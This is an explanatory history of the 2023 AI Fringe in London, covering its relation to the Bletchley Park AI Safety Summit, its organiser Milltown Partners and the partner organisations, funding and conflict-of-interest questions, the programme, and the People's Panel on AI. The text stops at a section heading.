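# The AI Fringe of 2023: how it began, who organised it and who paid for it

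## The Bletchley Park summit and the case for a public event beside it

The AI Fringe was a week of public talks and panels on artificial intelligence (AI), held mainly at the British Library in London from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Milltown Partners, a communications and policy firm, organised it with partners from industry, universities and civil society. In Britain, a "fringe" is a programme of smaller events held around a festival or party conference. This one accompanied the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Unlike the Summit, which was by invitation only, the AI Fringe was open to the public. It took its dates and much of its purpose from the Summit.

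### What the government planned

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Summit on 7 June 2023, while in Washington for talks with President Biden. In May he had received the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and a week before the announcement dozens of experts had publicly compared the danger from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, said that countries, technology companies and researchers would meet in the autumn and agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. It included supportive statements from the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British AI company Faculty, and from a Microsoft vice-president, but quoted nobody from a charity, a union or a university.

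The government announced the place and dates on 24 August. Bletchley Park, in Buckinghamshire, was the home of British codebreaking in the Second World War, and ministers emphasised this history. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* notes that Alan Turing worked there, as did Jack Good and Donald Michie, who later wrote extensively on AI. Sunak appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives to lead the negotiations.

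On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the meeting:

- a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them
- a process for continuing international collaboration after the Summit
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- subjects for joint safety research, including tests of what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good worldwide

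The Summit would focus on "frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event first published on 25 September, defines this as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that equal or surpass the most capable models of the day. A few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities also fell within the scope. Most of the time would go to two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse would include an attacker getting a model's help with a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control would mean advanced systems failing to act in line with human values and intentions. The government gave less prominence to misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. Without denying that these mattered, it held that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could deal with them better.

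### The guest list

The same introduction limited the meeting to around 100 participants. Clifford, who ran the investment firm Entrepreneur First, defended the number in a series of posts in early October, which UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported. He wrote that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, he said, but only companies "building the most powerful models" would get in. He said the point was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous, and denied that it was a way to "pull up the drawbridge" behind the big firms.

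The final list was broader than that. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees has 27 governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 46 bodies under "academia and civil society" and 40 from industry. The 40 included the chip designer ARM and the trade body techUK, neither of which builds frontier models. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the industry group had headquarters in the United States. The UK government later said that approximately 150 representatives attended over the two days.

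### The official run-up events

The government offered everyone else a programme of events before the Summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, held four official events with outside hosts.

| Date in October 2023 | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI | British strengths in AI safety and openings for international work |
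| 12 | The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences | AI for the public good |
| 17 | techUK, the technology industry's trade body | Opportunities, risks and the sector's own solutions |
| 25 | The Royal Society, the national academy of sciences | Safety risks across the scientific disciplines |

The programme then grew to 24 events, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of this engagement. Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution joined as partners, and business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks had separate roundtables. The public could also put questions online to Clifford on 2 October and to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, on 16 October.

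The consultation was real but mostly private. The British Academy, for example, describes its event as a private roundtable. Participants across the consultation broadly agreed with the government about frontier risks, but they also raised many issues that the Summit had set aside, such as deepfakes and disinformation, biased systems and the effect on jobs. Some worried that complicated rules would favour large companies, often foreign ones, over small firms that could not afford to comply. DSIT promised that the outcomes of the four official workshops would feed into the Summit's planning. But its summary, which it said did not represent a consensus, is dated 31 October, the day before the Summit opened. The government had already published the Summit programme by then.

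### Two complaints and an open letter

Critics objected to the Summit's focus on frontier AI and to its guest list. Soon after the government explained the Summit's scope, and weeks before the event, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to broaden it. Objections to the guest list grew as it became clear who would attend.

An open letter to Sunak on 30 October joined the two. Three organisations coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign; and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the main American and European union federations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*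 (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), written for Connected by Data, set out the letter's argument. The signatories objected that the Summit was a "closed door event", preoccupied with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They said AI was already doing harm, for instance when an algorithm fired a worker or a lender profiled an applicant unfairly by postcode. They asked that the communities most exposed to such harms get "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed.

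Some of the signatories were hard to dismiss as outsiders. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* highlighted Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had been interim chair of the advisory board at the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group made perhaps the most pointed criticism. She said British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decision-making, so a focus on future catastrophe diverted attention from the government's own conduct.

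Sunak had given his reasons four days earlier in a speech at the Royal Society. He said existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over "right now", but the consequences would be so serious if it materialised that governments had to address it. He wanted the Summit to produce the first international statement on the nature of these risks, as a basis for later action. He also opposed rushing to legislate for a technology that nobody yet fully understood.

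The two sides disagreed about what the summit should prioritise but hardly at all about the facts, since the government had said openly what it was leaving to other forums. The complaint about the guest list is partly correct. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute appear both among the letter's supporters and on the government's list, which also includes the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against bias in AI. People who worked on present harms were therefore not entirely excluded, but most of the 46 bodies under "academia and civil society" were universities, research institutes and think tanks. The list includes no trade unions and none of the three organisations that coordinated the letter.

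### How the AI Fringe began

The letter came out on the day the AI Fringe opened, so it cannot have prompted the event. Planning had started weeks before, though the early notices are hard to date exactly. HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), an undated post from before the event, already refers to the AI Fringe as running alongside the Summit. HVM was about to facilitate the People's Panel on AI, a small group of members of the public who would follow the week and write recommendations. The panel already had a recruiter and several supporting organisations by then, which suggests that the people involved had known about the AI Fringe for some time.

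The law firm Clifford Chance may well have been the first to mention the AI Fringe. Its *Tech Policy Horizon Scanner* (2023), a round-up of September's news on a page dated October, said "We are organising an AI Fringe", gave the full dates and pointed readers to a website. An undated post in Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* also suggests that the event was known about in September. The post advertises a briefing at the end of October and says its author had circulated a note "one month ago" proposing that citizens review the coming Summit and AI Fringe. The government announced the Summit's dates on 24 August, and the AI Fringe's five days fit around them. The organisers therefore probably fixed their week after that announcement, unless they had advance word, and before Clifford Chance's round-up.

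It is less clear who first had the idea. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who spoke at the event, came closest to naming someone. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) calls Aidan Peppin of Milltown Partners "one of the forces behind" it, but does not say the idea was his. Faculty described itself as a "founding partner", and Clifford Chance also claimed a share by writing "we". The event looks more like a plan that several organisations took up together than one person's proposal, though that is a guess from how they wrote about it.

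In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the report that followed the event, the organisers list three goals: to gather opinion from companies, universities and civil society groups on how AI can be safe and useful; to give a platform to all communities, including "those historically underrepresented"; and to improve understanding of AI so that organisations can harness its benefits. They write that the event "was conceived as a complement" to the Summit and was separate from it. The chapter on civil society, which the Ada Lovelace Institute edited, has a different emphasis. It describes the AI Fringe as having "emerged, in part," to bring more public and civil society voices into a discussion that the Summit had started.

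Earlier sources support the report's account of the event's aims, which was written afterwards. Before the event, Clifford Chance wrote of wanting to "inform, expand and progress the conversation about AI". AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023), a notice published three days after the event closed, gives the first two goals in much the same words. The third goal concerns organisations that want to use AI. The organisers also hoped to show off Britain's "thriving ecosystem" in the field, as did ministers.

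### A complement, and a more critical neighbour

Faculty's *The first AI Fringe*, published on 26 October 2023, presents the event as an addition to the Summit, not a protest against it. In it, the company's co-founder Angie Ma called it "right" for the Summit to concentrate on the risks from the most recent advances in AI. She argued that a government summit could only fit so many people and that others in business, academia and wider society ought to contribute as well. Ma therefore rejected the complaint about the Summit's narrow subject, but answered the complaint about its closed guest list by offering the AI Fringe as a way to add more voices and topics in the same week.

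Faculty had a place at Bletchley Park, so it did not need the AI Fringe to get a hearing. Google DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, also had places there, and Clifford Chance had named both as fellow organisers. The government was friendly to the AI Fringe. Donelan spoke on the opening morning and, in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, called such events "absolutely crucial" for making the voices of broader society heard. Critics of the Summit also took part. Connected by Data, which had helped to coordinate the open letter, ran the People's Panel at the AI Fringe in the same week.

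The AI and Society Forum, a one-day event at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October, was a more natural place than the AI Fringe for open opposition to the Summit's agenda. Monckton Chambers' *AI and Society Forum event* (2023) describes it as a gathering of civil society and AI experts ahead of the Summit. All three coordinators of the letter were due to speak there. Connected by Data also led a workshop, listed in its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) as "Writing an alternative agenda for the AI Safety Summit", which challenged the Summit more directly than anything in the AI Fringe's stated goals.

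The boundary between the two was loose, and the same newsletter lists the AI and Society Forum under the heading "The Fringe". But the Forum's organisers thought some people were under-represented at the other events "around the AI Fringe and Safety Summit", even though the AI Fringe had set out to widen the conversation. To help them attend, the organisers released free tickets in batches, with allocations for groups such as campaigners, academics and funders.

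## Milltown Partners, the partner organisations and the money

Milltown Partners, the firm that organised the AI Fringe, advises companies and prominent people on their reputations and on public policy. It was founded in 2013, according to *Milltown Partners*, a company profile on the recruitment website Built In. An employee ownership trust holds the firm's shares on behalf of its staff. In a job advertisement, the firm said this made it "fully independent". It is independent in the sense that no outside shareholder can give it orders, but its income comes from clients, many of which are technology companies with a stake in how governments treat AI.

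### What the firm sells

On its website, Milltown Partners offers help with fundraising, stock market flotations, mergers, crises and raising the profile of business leaders. It also offers to steer clients through "regulatory debates to protect and grow businesses" and to build support for their policies and practices. It works for technology companies, investors, consumer brands, sports teams and influential individuals.

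The firm is more explicit about its political work in Best in Brussels' *Milltown Partners* (2025), an entry in a directory of public affairs consultancies. Milltown opened its Brussels office in 2023, the year of the AI Fringe. Its services there include "policy influencing", which means approaching the right people in the political process at the right moment. The firm advertises strong connections in the main European political groups and the European Commission. It also has a network of "third-party stakeholders for ad-hoc campaigns and coordinated advocacy efforts", meaning outside organisations that may argue a case alongside a client. Its policy staff have come from governments, EU institutions and companies such as Google, Facebook, Uber and Airbnb.

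Technology policy was a growing part of Milltown's business in 2023. That year it bought Taso Advisory, a technology policy consultancy with offices in London, Brussels and Dublin, according to *Ben Greenstone*, a profile of Taso's founder by the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network. Greenstone had advised several UK ministers before starting Taso in 2019. Its clients included some of the world's largest technology companies, but they are not named in the profile.

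### Its clients in 2023

It is much harder to establish which technology companies Milltown was working for in October 2023. PRCA (2025), the trade association for public relations firms, publishes a quarterly register in which consultancies list their lobbying staff and paying clients. Milltown has no entry under its own name for June to August 2023 or for the following quarter, which covers the week of the AI Fringe. But the register is voluntary, so the gap does not mean that Milltown had no lobbying clients. Britain also has a statutory register of consultant lobbyists, but it covers only direct contact with ministers and the most senior officials.

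Ireland has a broader compulsory register, which Milltown joined in February 2023. Its entry, Lobbying.ie's *Milltown Partners Group Limited (Milltown Partners)* (2023), lists public relations as the firm's main activity and Greenstone as the person responsible. In one return, Milltown declared that it had arranged meetings with Irish officials for Intuit, an American maker of accounting software, about how small and medium-sized Irish firms were taking up AI. Milltown has therefore lobbied on AI for a technology company, but the date of the meetings is unclear and they may have taken place after the AI Fringe.

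All the lists that name Milltown Partners' clients date from after the 2023 AI Fringe. In 2025 the firm listed its key clients in Brussels as Dropbox, Intuit, Indeed, Trustpilot and Nextdoor. The list in the 2026 edition of Best in Brussels dropped Intuit and Nextdoor and added Lyft, Mozilla and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. None of these companies developed frontier models. Two of them took part in the Fringe, Mozilla as a partner and the jobs website Indeed by supplying a speaker for a panel on skills. Either may have become a client only afterwards.

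### What the convenor did

The best official evidence of Milltown's role is the speech that Donelan, the technology secretary, gave on the opening morning. She thanked Milltown by name, and then "everyone involved", for putting on events in London and in cities including Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. She mentioned no other organiser in that passage. Gina Neff also described Aidan Peppin, of Milltown, as one of the forces behind the event. Milltown has kept the role since, presenting events such as *AI Fringe x techUK* in 2026.

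The organisers' own report describes a smaller role for Milltown. It lists the firm as one of five members of the editorial team, with the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, Faculty and the research programme Responsible AI UK. It also includes Milltown among the partners, but gives it no title such as convenor or host. Someone who read only the report would think the AI Fringe was a joint production in which Milltown was one participant among many.

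Both descriptions may be accurate. Milltown brought the organisations together and ran the event, while some of them took charge of their own part of it. For example, the AI Standards Hub, which works on technical standards for AI, itself chose the panel on standards, as it explains in *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* (2023).

Milltown had another link with at least one partner, the law firm Clifford Chance, with which it produced "Responsible AI in Practice", a report on what the public expects of those who develop and deploy AI. Milltown's undated list of publications places the report between its reviews of the 2023 and 2024 Midas Lists, which rank venture capitalists, so it probably came out within about a year of the AI Fringe. Clifford Chance had also been early to announce the AI Fringe. The report alone is weak evidence of a special alliance, since Milltown also published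 a study of online child safety with Baker McKenzie, a law firm that was not an AI Fringe partner.

### The 24 partners

The organisers' report ends with links to the websites of 24 partners, including Milltown. It presents them as one group "from across industry, civil society and academia", so the sorting below is approximate.

| Kind | Partners |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors (10) | Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance, Faculty, Google DeepMind and Milltown Partners; Accenture (consulting), Barclays (banking), Ginkgo Bioworks (biotechnology), Phoenix Court (venture capital) and Workday (business software) |
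| Trade and standards bodies (3) | British Standards Institution; Startup Coalition, which lobbies for start-ups; techUK |
| Academies and research bodies (4) | The Alan Turing Institute; British Academy; Responsible AI UK; Royal Academy of Engineering |
| Civil society (7) | Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society; Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group; Colorintech, which promotes diversity in technology; Institute for the Future of Work; Mozilla; Open Data Institute; Partnership on AI |

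Half of the 24 partners represent business, if techUK and Startup Coalition are counted with the ten companies and investors. Some of the other classifications are debatable, since Mozilla is a non-profit foundation that owns a software company and the Partnership on AI has technology companies among its members. Even so, civil society had a real presence, and no company or sector had a majority.

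Sana Khareghani of Responsible AI UK, a former head of the government's Office for AI, said in King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023) that Responsible AI UK wanted the AI Fringe to show the world British research on responsible AI. Several partners also worked with the government in the same weeks. Three of the four hosts of DSIT's official workshops were AI Fringe partners, and the British Academy held an AI Fringe event as well as its official roundtable.

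Google DeepMind was the only partner developing frontier models at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are not listed as partners, and there is no public explanation. They may have declined, or Milltown may never have asked them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and OpenUK, which promotes open technology, are not listed either, but a GitHub policy manager and the head of OpenUK took part in a session on open-source AI during the week. Faculty called OpenAI "our partner" when it previewed the event, but it was referring to a business relationship between the two companies.

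The list includes no trade unions. It also leaves out the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, two of the three coordinators of the open letter to Sunak. The Institute for the Future of Work studies employment, but it is a research body and does not represent workers. The Summit's guest list had the same gap, although anyone could attend the AI Fringe.

More surprisingly, the list also leaves out Connected by Data, the letter's third coordinator, which ran the People's Panel and helped edit the report in which the list appears. It also omits Promising Trouble, a social enterprise that contributed to the civil society chapter. The list is therefore an incomplete record of who did the work, and it does not show who gave money.

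The British Library is also not on the list, although most of the main programme took place in its Knowledge Centre. This suggests that it was a venue, not an organiser. The Knowledge Centre hires out its rooms for conferences, and Milltown or a sponsor may well have paid for them, but the library could also have discounted or waived the fee.

### Who paid

No budget for the AI Fringe seems to be public, nor any list of who contributed what. The organisers thank no funders in their report and do not mention costs. The available evidence is a few remarks by participants, only one of which points to a sponsor of the whole event.

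That sponsor was Faculty, which sells AI systems and advice to companies and public bodies. Faculty called itself a "founding partner", which could mean many things, but in an invitation to a party during the event, Faculty (2023) described itself more definitely as a "proud sponsor of the AI Fringe event series". Sponsors usually give money, though some provide staff or services instead, and Faculty named no sum. Faculty's own party, on 2 November, offered cocktails and "top-tier networking" on the tenth floor of The Standard, a London hotel, to celebrate both the Summit and the AI Fringe.

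Faculty was prominent in the programme. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, was to speak on a panel about AI hype with the head of Accenture in the UK, an Oxford philosopher and a Financial Times editor. Another employee was to join the skills panel. Faculty also edited the industry chapter of the report. In Faculty's preview of the event, Warner recommended "narrow" AI tools with fixed goals, such as software that forecasts when hospital patients can go home. He argued that these are safer than general systems and usually more successful. This may be good advice, but it also suits Faculty, which builds such tools.

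None of this shows that Faculty paid to speak. Accenture was on the same panel, and there is no record of it sponsoring anything. Faculty was also an obvious choice for a British event about AI in business. But without a list of sponsors, outsiders cannot compare the sponsors with the speakers.

Ticket sales are unlikely to have covered the cost of the rooms, staff and filming. OpenUK listed its session as free, and there is no sign that the organisers charged for the others. Milltown probably met part of the cost through its employees' time, as the partners did when they planned panels and drafted chapters. The firm says it does pro bono work, and it may have treated the AI Fringe as such, or as a way to become known in AI policy. It could also have charged the partners a fee, since organisations may be called partners whether or not they pay.

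Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI with support from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Cambridge University's Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and the same university's Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute were also AI Fringe partners, but neither Milltown nor Faculty was among the panel's supporters. The organisers do not say how much of this support was money. The separate backing matters because the panel's members were there to judge the debate, and they would have had less credibility if the companies on stage had been paying for them.

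The civil society partners complained about money in their chapter of the report. They wrote that the AI Fringe had highlighted "fantastic work already taking place", but that much of it ran on "good will without proper support". In context, the complaint concerns the everyday work of civil society organisations, not the AI Fringe's own finances. They called that work "critically underfunded" and wanted the government to pay for it. The complaint is still relevant to the event, because a large company can easily send a director to a panel, while a small charity may have to drop something else for the day. If the AI Fringe did not pay for people's time, and there is no evidence that it did, then charities were not on an equal footing with companies even if both were invited.

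### Clients with a stake in the debate

Technology companies pay Milltown to influence debates about regulation, and the AI Fringe was largely a debate about regulation. This is an obvious conflict of interest, though no published critic of the AI Fringe seems to have raised it.

The worry holds even if everyone at Milltown acted in good faith. A convenor chooses whom to approach first and judges which subjects are reasonable, and people who depend on clients' fees may make those choices cautiously without noticing. The event also benefited Milltown, which spent the autumn dealing with ministers, academies and campaign groups. A firm that offers clients a network of third parties for advocacy can use such contacts for years.

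The best reply is that Milltown had too little control to bias the result. Several partners, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had the expertise and motive to object to a pro-industry programme. Milltown was only one of five voices on the editorial team. The sessions were open, and AIhub was directing readers to recordings three days after the week ended, so anyone could check for bias. The civil society partners also used the report to argue that voluntary codes of practice, like those companies had discussed at the Summit, do not make companies put safety first. A firm intent on protecting technology clients would probably not have wanted to publish that argument.

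This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Fringe was a front for industry, though it is less convincing on what was left out. Partners can object to a biased panel, but they are less likely to notice a subject or speaker that nobody proposed. The reply also doesn't address disclosure or the contacts Milltown gained. Milltown could have dealt with most of the problem by publishing a list of its technology clients next to the list of partners. If confidentiality prevented that, it could at least have said which speakers came from companies it advised.

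There is no list of Milltown's clients from 2023 to compare with the AI Fringe programme. A later event shows why one would be useful. In 2026 Startup Coalition, one of the 2023 partners, held a conference on the government's AI plans, "supported by our friends at Milltown Partners". CoreWeave's vice-president for strategy was on the first panel with DSIT's director general for AI, and a Milltown partner chaired the second. The directory for that year lists CoreWeave among Milltown's key clients, although CoreWeave may have become a client after the conference. The event page mentioned Milltown's support, but not that CoreWeave was, or would soon be, its client. Such overlaps are ordinary in public affairs, and there is no sign of anything improper.

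## The week at the British Library and its distance from government

The AI Fringe held its main sessions during office hours in the British Library's Knowledge Centre on Euston Road. On the Thursday they ran from 8.30am to 4.30pm, according to *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023), a notice from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the Cambridge research centre that Gina Neff directs. The Library seems to have contributed little beyond the rooms, since no published account credits it with planning a session or choosing a speaker.

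Each day had a theme, as AIhub listed them.

| Date in 2023 | Theme | Some of the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Expanding the conversation: AI for everyone | AI hype; AI and privilege; research across the UK's regions |
| 31 October | Expanding the conversation: Defining AI safety in practice | Technical standards; why AI safety matters now |
| 1 November | Digging deeper: AI, biology, people, culture and climate | Public voice and AI |
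| 2 November | Digging deeper: Work, safety, law and democracy | The future of work; the regulators' view; protecting democratic institutions |
| 3 November | Looking ahead: What next for AI? | Protecting creators in the age of AI |

The organisers also promised to stream every session live and post it on YouTube, according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2023), through which four British regulators coordinate their work.

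Other events took place around London and beyond. King's College London held two at its Science Gallery, one on climate change and one on ethics. The British Academy and UCL Public Policy held a free debate on AI and work at the Academy's building. In Cambridge, researchers invited the public onto two double-decker buses for 15-minute conversations about AI a week before the university's London session, according to an announcement by ai@cam, the university's AI programme.

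No total attendance figure for the AI Fringe seems to be public. The only available figure is for an evening of short talks at a ping-pong club in Farringdon, which about 180 people attended, according to Digital Science's *FuturePub London* (2023). Digital Science, a research technology company, had run these evenings since 2014 and thanked the AI Fringe for "featuring" this one. The programme therefore included at least one event that the organisers promoted but did not create.

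### Who planned the sessions

How much the hosts controlled varied from session to session.

The AI Standards Hub held a panel on 31 October with five speakers, from the University of Cambridge, the British Standards Institution, the technology company Dragonfly, the innovation centre Digital Catapult and Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. They discussed how standards could make AI safer, including frontier AI, and who should help to write them. The British Standards Institution, an AI Fringe partner, had a speaker on a panel about its own line of work, but the panel also included a consumer representative.

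At noon the same day, while that panel was still running, the venture capital firm Phoenix Court hosted a discussion of responsible AI. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute led it, and another investor, Radical Ventures, partnered on it. Phoenix Court's *Responsible AI as part of the AI Fringe* (2023) reports that the speakers covered regulation, transparency and human rights. Technology investors have an interest in how such a discussion goes, but they chose a researcher from an institute that favours strong regulation to lead this one.

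The research programme Responsible AI UK mostly presented its own work. Martha Lane Fox, the internet entrepreneur and peer, hosted a session on 30 October in which members of its team reported on their consultations around the country. Neff took from it a warning that discussions of responsible AI could ignore regional economies. Lane Fox gave the example of meetings in Doncaster that had shown how unevenly prepared the country was. *Vision to Reality* (2024), the programme's first annual report, puts the consultations at more than 20 roundtables across the four nations and lists the AI Fringe among events the programme "co-organised". Neff, whose diary is the fullest account of the week by one person, was the programme's deputy chief executive and so wrote as an insider.

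Partners therefore had real control over their own sessions. There is no public account of how organisations were chosen for slots, or how speakers were chosen for sessions without an obvious host. There isn't any record of a board, steering group or advisory committee for the AI Fringe either. The "Advisory Group" mentioned in some accounts belonged to the People's Panel on AI, and the editorial team of five organisations worked on the report published afterwards.

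### The People's Panel on AI

The best-documented part of the week is the eleven-member People's Panel. Connected by Data and its facilitator, Hopkins Van Mil (HVM), a firm that runs public deliberations, had six weeks to design and deliver it.

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery, recruited the panel by writing to a list of people who had agreed to hear about such exercises. Tim Davies (2023), research and practice director at Connected by Data, reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that more than 490 volunteered. The foundation drew twelve at random, within quotas designed to balance the group. Half were women, their ages ranged from 22 to 70, and their ethnic mix roughly matched that of the UK, though all came from England. Some could already explain how AI worked, and others had never thought about it. Twelve people joined an introductory video call on 25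 October, but the organisers' final list has eleven names.

The panel was in London from Tuesday to Friday. On the first afternoon the members heard Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who was then a senior executive at Meta, and then discussed the day with Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*). On Wednesday they tried out AI tools and were surprised that ChatGPT still named Boris Johnson as prime minister, because its information stopped in January 2022. They also met scientists one to one in the Hopes and Fears Lab, a set of cardboard booths that the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public had brought from Cambridge. At a session on public voice, the members asked whether the whole discussion had wrongly started with the technology instead of with "what is good for society" (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin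 3*).

On Thursday they watched recordings of the previous day's closing session at Bletchley Park and questioned four specialists, one of them an official from DSIT. They agreed their recommendations on Friday morning and presented them that afternoon at Friends House, across the road from the Library. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published all seven the same day:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south included in regulation.
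2. A British system of governance with citizens at its heart. Roundtables of specialists would supply evidence, and government and citizens would work with them on decisions.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition for workers, with training, so that nobody is left behind. Employers could pay into a fund for this.
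5. A continued national conversation about AI, including the People's Panel itself. The members pointed out that the state already trusts citizens to serve on juries.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency at all times from everyone involved. One possibility was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect intellectual property but which others could open when something went wrong.

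The panel also set some red lines, including that AI should not increase inequality or division and should not replace judges or jurors. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) summarises these from HVM's findings.

The panel members reviewed the AI Fringe and the Summit together, and their verdict was mixed. They were glad to hear about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and to find that not everyone thought AI was a good idea. They wanted to hear more about climate, the harm AI was already doing through social media, how citizens should be involved, and technologists' power. That last gap is notable because technology companies and their advisers had helped plan the programme, although the panel attended only some of the sessions.

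### How much eleven people can show

A group of eleven people is too small to measure public opinion. If one person in ten holds a certain view, there is a 31% chance that nobody in a random group of eleven holds it. The members of this group had also volunteered from a list of people already open to taking part, and had given up most of a week, so the group probably left out many people who were too busy or not interested. In the chapter that Connected by Data edited for the AI Fringe report, the organisers concede that no one group can speak for the whole public and that the members did not agree on everything.

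The panel is better evidence on whether people without technical training can contribute to AI policy. Its recommendations are specific enough to argue with, and the flight recorder is a practical idea that a specialist might have proposed. At a discussion that Connected by Data (2024) wrote up, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute sensibly distinguished surveys, which capture the attitudes of many people, from deliberation, which is more useful where people have to weigh one aim against another. HVM's director, Henrietta Hopkins, had worried that six weeks was too short to do the job properly, but later said that the speed had helped and that the team had kept to its principles.

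Most of this praise comes from people with a stake in the method. Two of the seven recommendations ask for the public to have a say over AI, which Connected by Data campaigns for. The members probably believed in this, but they had spent four days with organisers who believed in it too. The panel was also less detached from the AI Fringe than its separate funding suggests. Milltown, the firm that ran the event, advised on the panel's review of it through Lex Harrison, a Milltown director who sat on the panel's Advisory Group. Reeve, whose institute was an AI Fringe partner and paid for the independent evaluation, sat on the group too. There is no sign that either of them softened the panel's conclusions, and Milltown's cooperation may have got the members into the sessions.

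The panel remained active after the week ended. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, told the members that their event had been the most important of the week for him. The trade body then gave the panel half an hour near the start of its digital ethics conference on 6 December, according to techUK (2023). Members also kept meeting online every month, though nobody had planned this, and Connected by Data promised to support them until the end of March 2024. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) urged future summits and conferences to run a similar review and their sponsors to pay for it.

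### Separate organisers, and an agenda set by contrast

AIhub described the AI Fringe as "run completely independently" of the Summit, and King's College London called it "independent from, but complementary to" the government's meeting. Both were probably repeating the organisers' own description, which seems accurate, at least about how the event was organised. A private firm ran it, and there is no evidence that DSIT commissioned it, paid for it or approved the programme.

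Some public money was involved indirectly. Responsible AI UK has £35 million from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, which DSIT sponsors. The British Library is also a public institution, sponsored by the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. But a research grant or a publicly funded building gives ministers no say over who sits on a panel, and nobody has suggested that they tried to influence the choice.

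The agenda also differed from the government's. Harrison said the aim was to talk about AI's effects on society now, and not purely about existential harms. In the session on creators, for example, a photographer, a copyright scholar and others discussed how artists could be paid when AI models draw on their work, and whether that would require enforceable international rules (Steve Bergson, *Event Report*, 2023). Copyright was well outside the Summit's scope. Some speakers also wanted more from government than ministers were offering. After her panel on the future of work, Neff wrote that without meaningful regulation the risks of frontier models would be a burden on "us". A week earlier, Sunak had argued against rushing to legislate.

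But the Summit still shaped the programme, because the organisers, though free to choose their own subjects, had set out to cover what it left out. The second day was about what "AI safety" should mean, a question that was in the news largely because of the Summit. Neff, who was broadly in favour of the Summit, thought that day's closing conversation pointed the audience towards it "after two days of talking about expanding the canvas".

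### Open sessions and private dinners

The AI Fringe differed from the Summit most in how open it was to the public. The British Academy, for example, held a private official roundtable for DSIT and an AI Fringe debate that anyone could attend. Davies complained that the government's official events in the run-up to the Summit had involved few, if any, direct discussions with the public.

Although the event was open to the public, anyone with a job needed time off to attend on a weekday, and anyone outside London had to travel. On the opening day, Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub, raised the harder problem of visas. She described her own journey to get into the UK and asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get a visa. They could have watched the livestream, but it would not have let them meet other attendees.

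Much of the week's business took place over drinks and dinner. On the Monday, the City of London and DSIT gave a dinner on AI and innovation at Guildhall, which Neff attended after her day at the AI Fringe. On the Thursday, Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind and Aaron Rosenberg of Radical Ventures invited what Neff calls "a small group of leaders in AI policy" to dinner. The guests came from both the Summit and the AI Fringe and included Strait, Milltown's Aidan Peppin and the researcher Deborah Raji. People from the two events could talk to each other at both dinners, which were outside the public programme and closed to the public.

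### Ministers, regulators and a party at Google DeepMind

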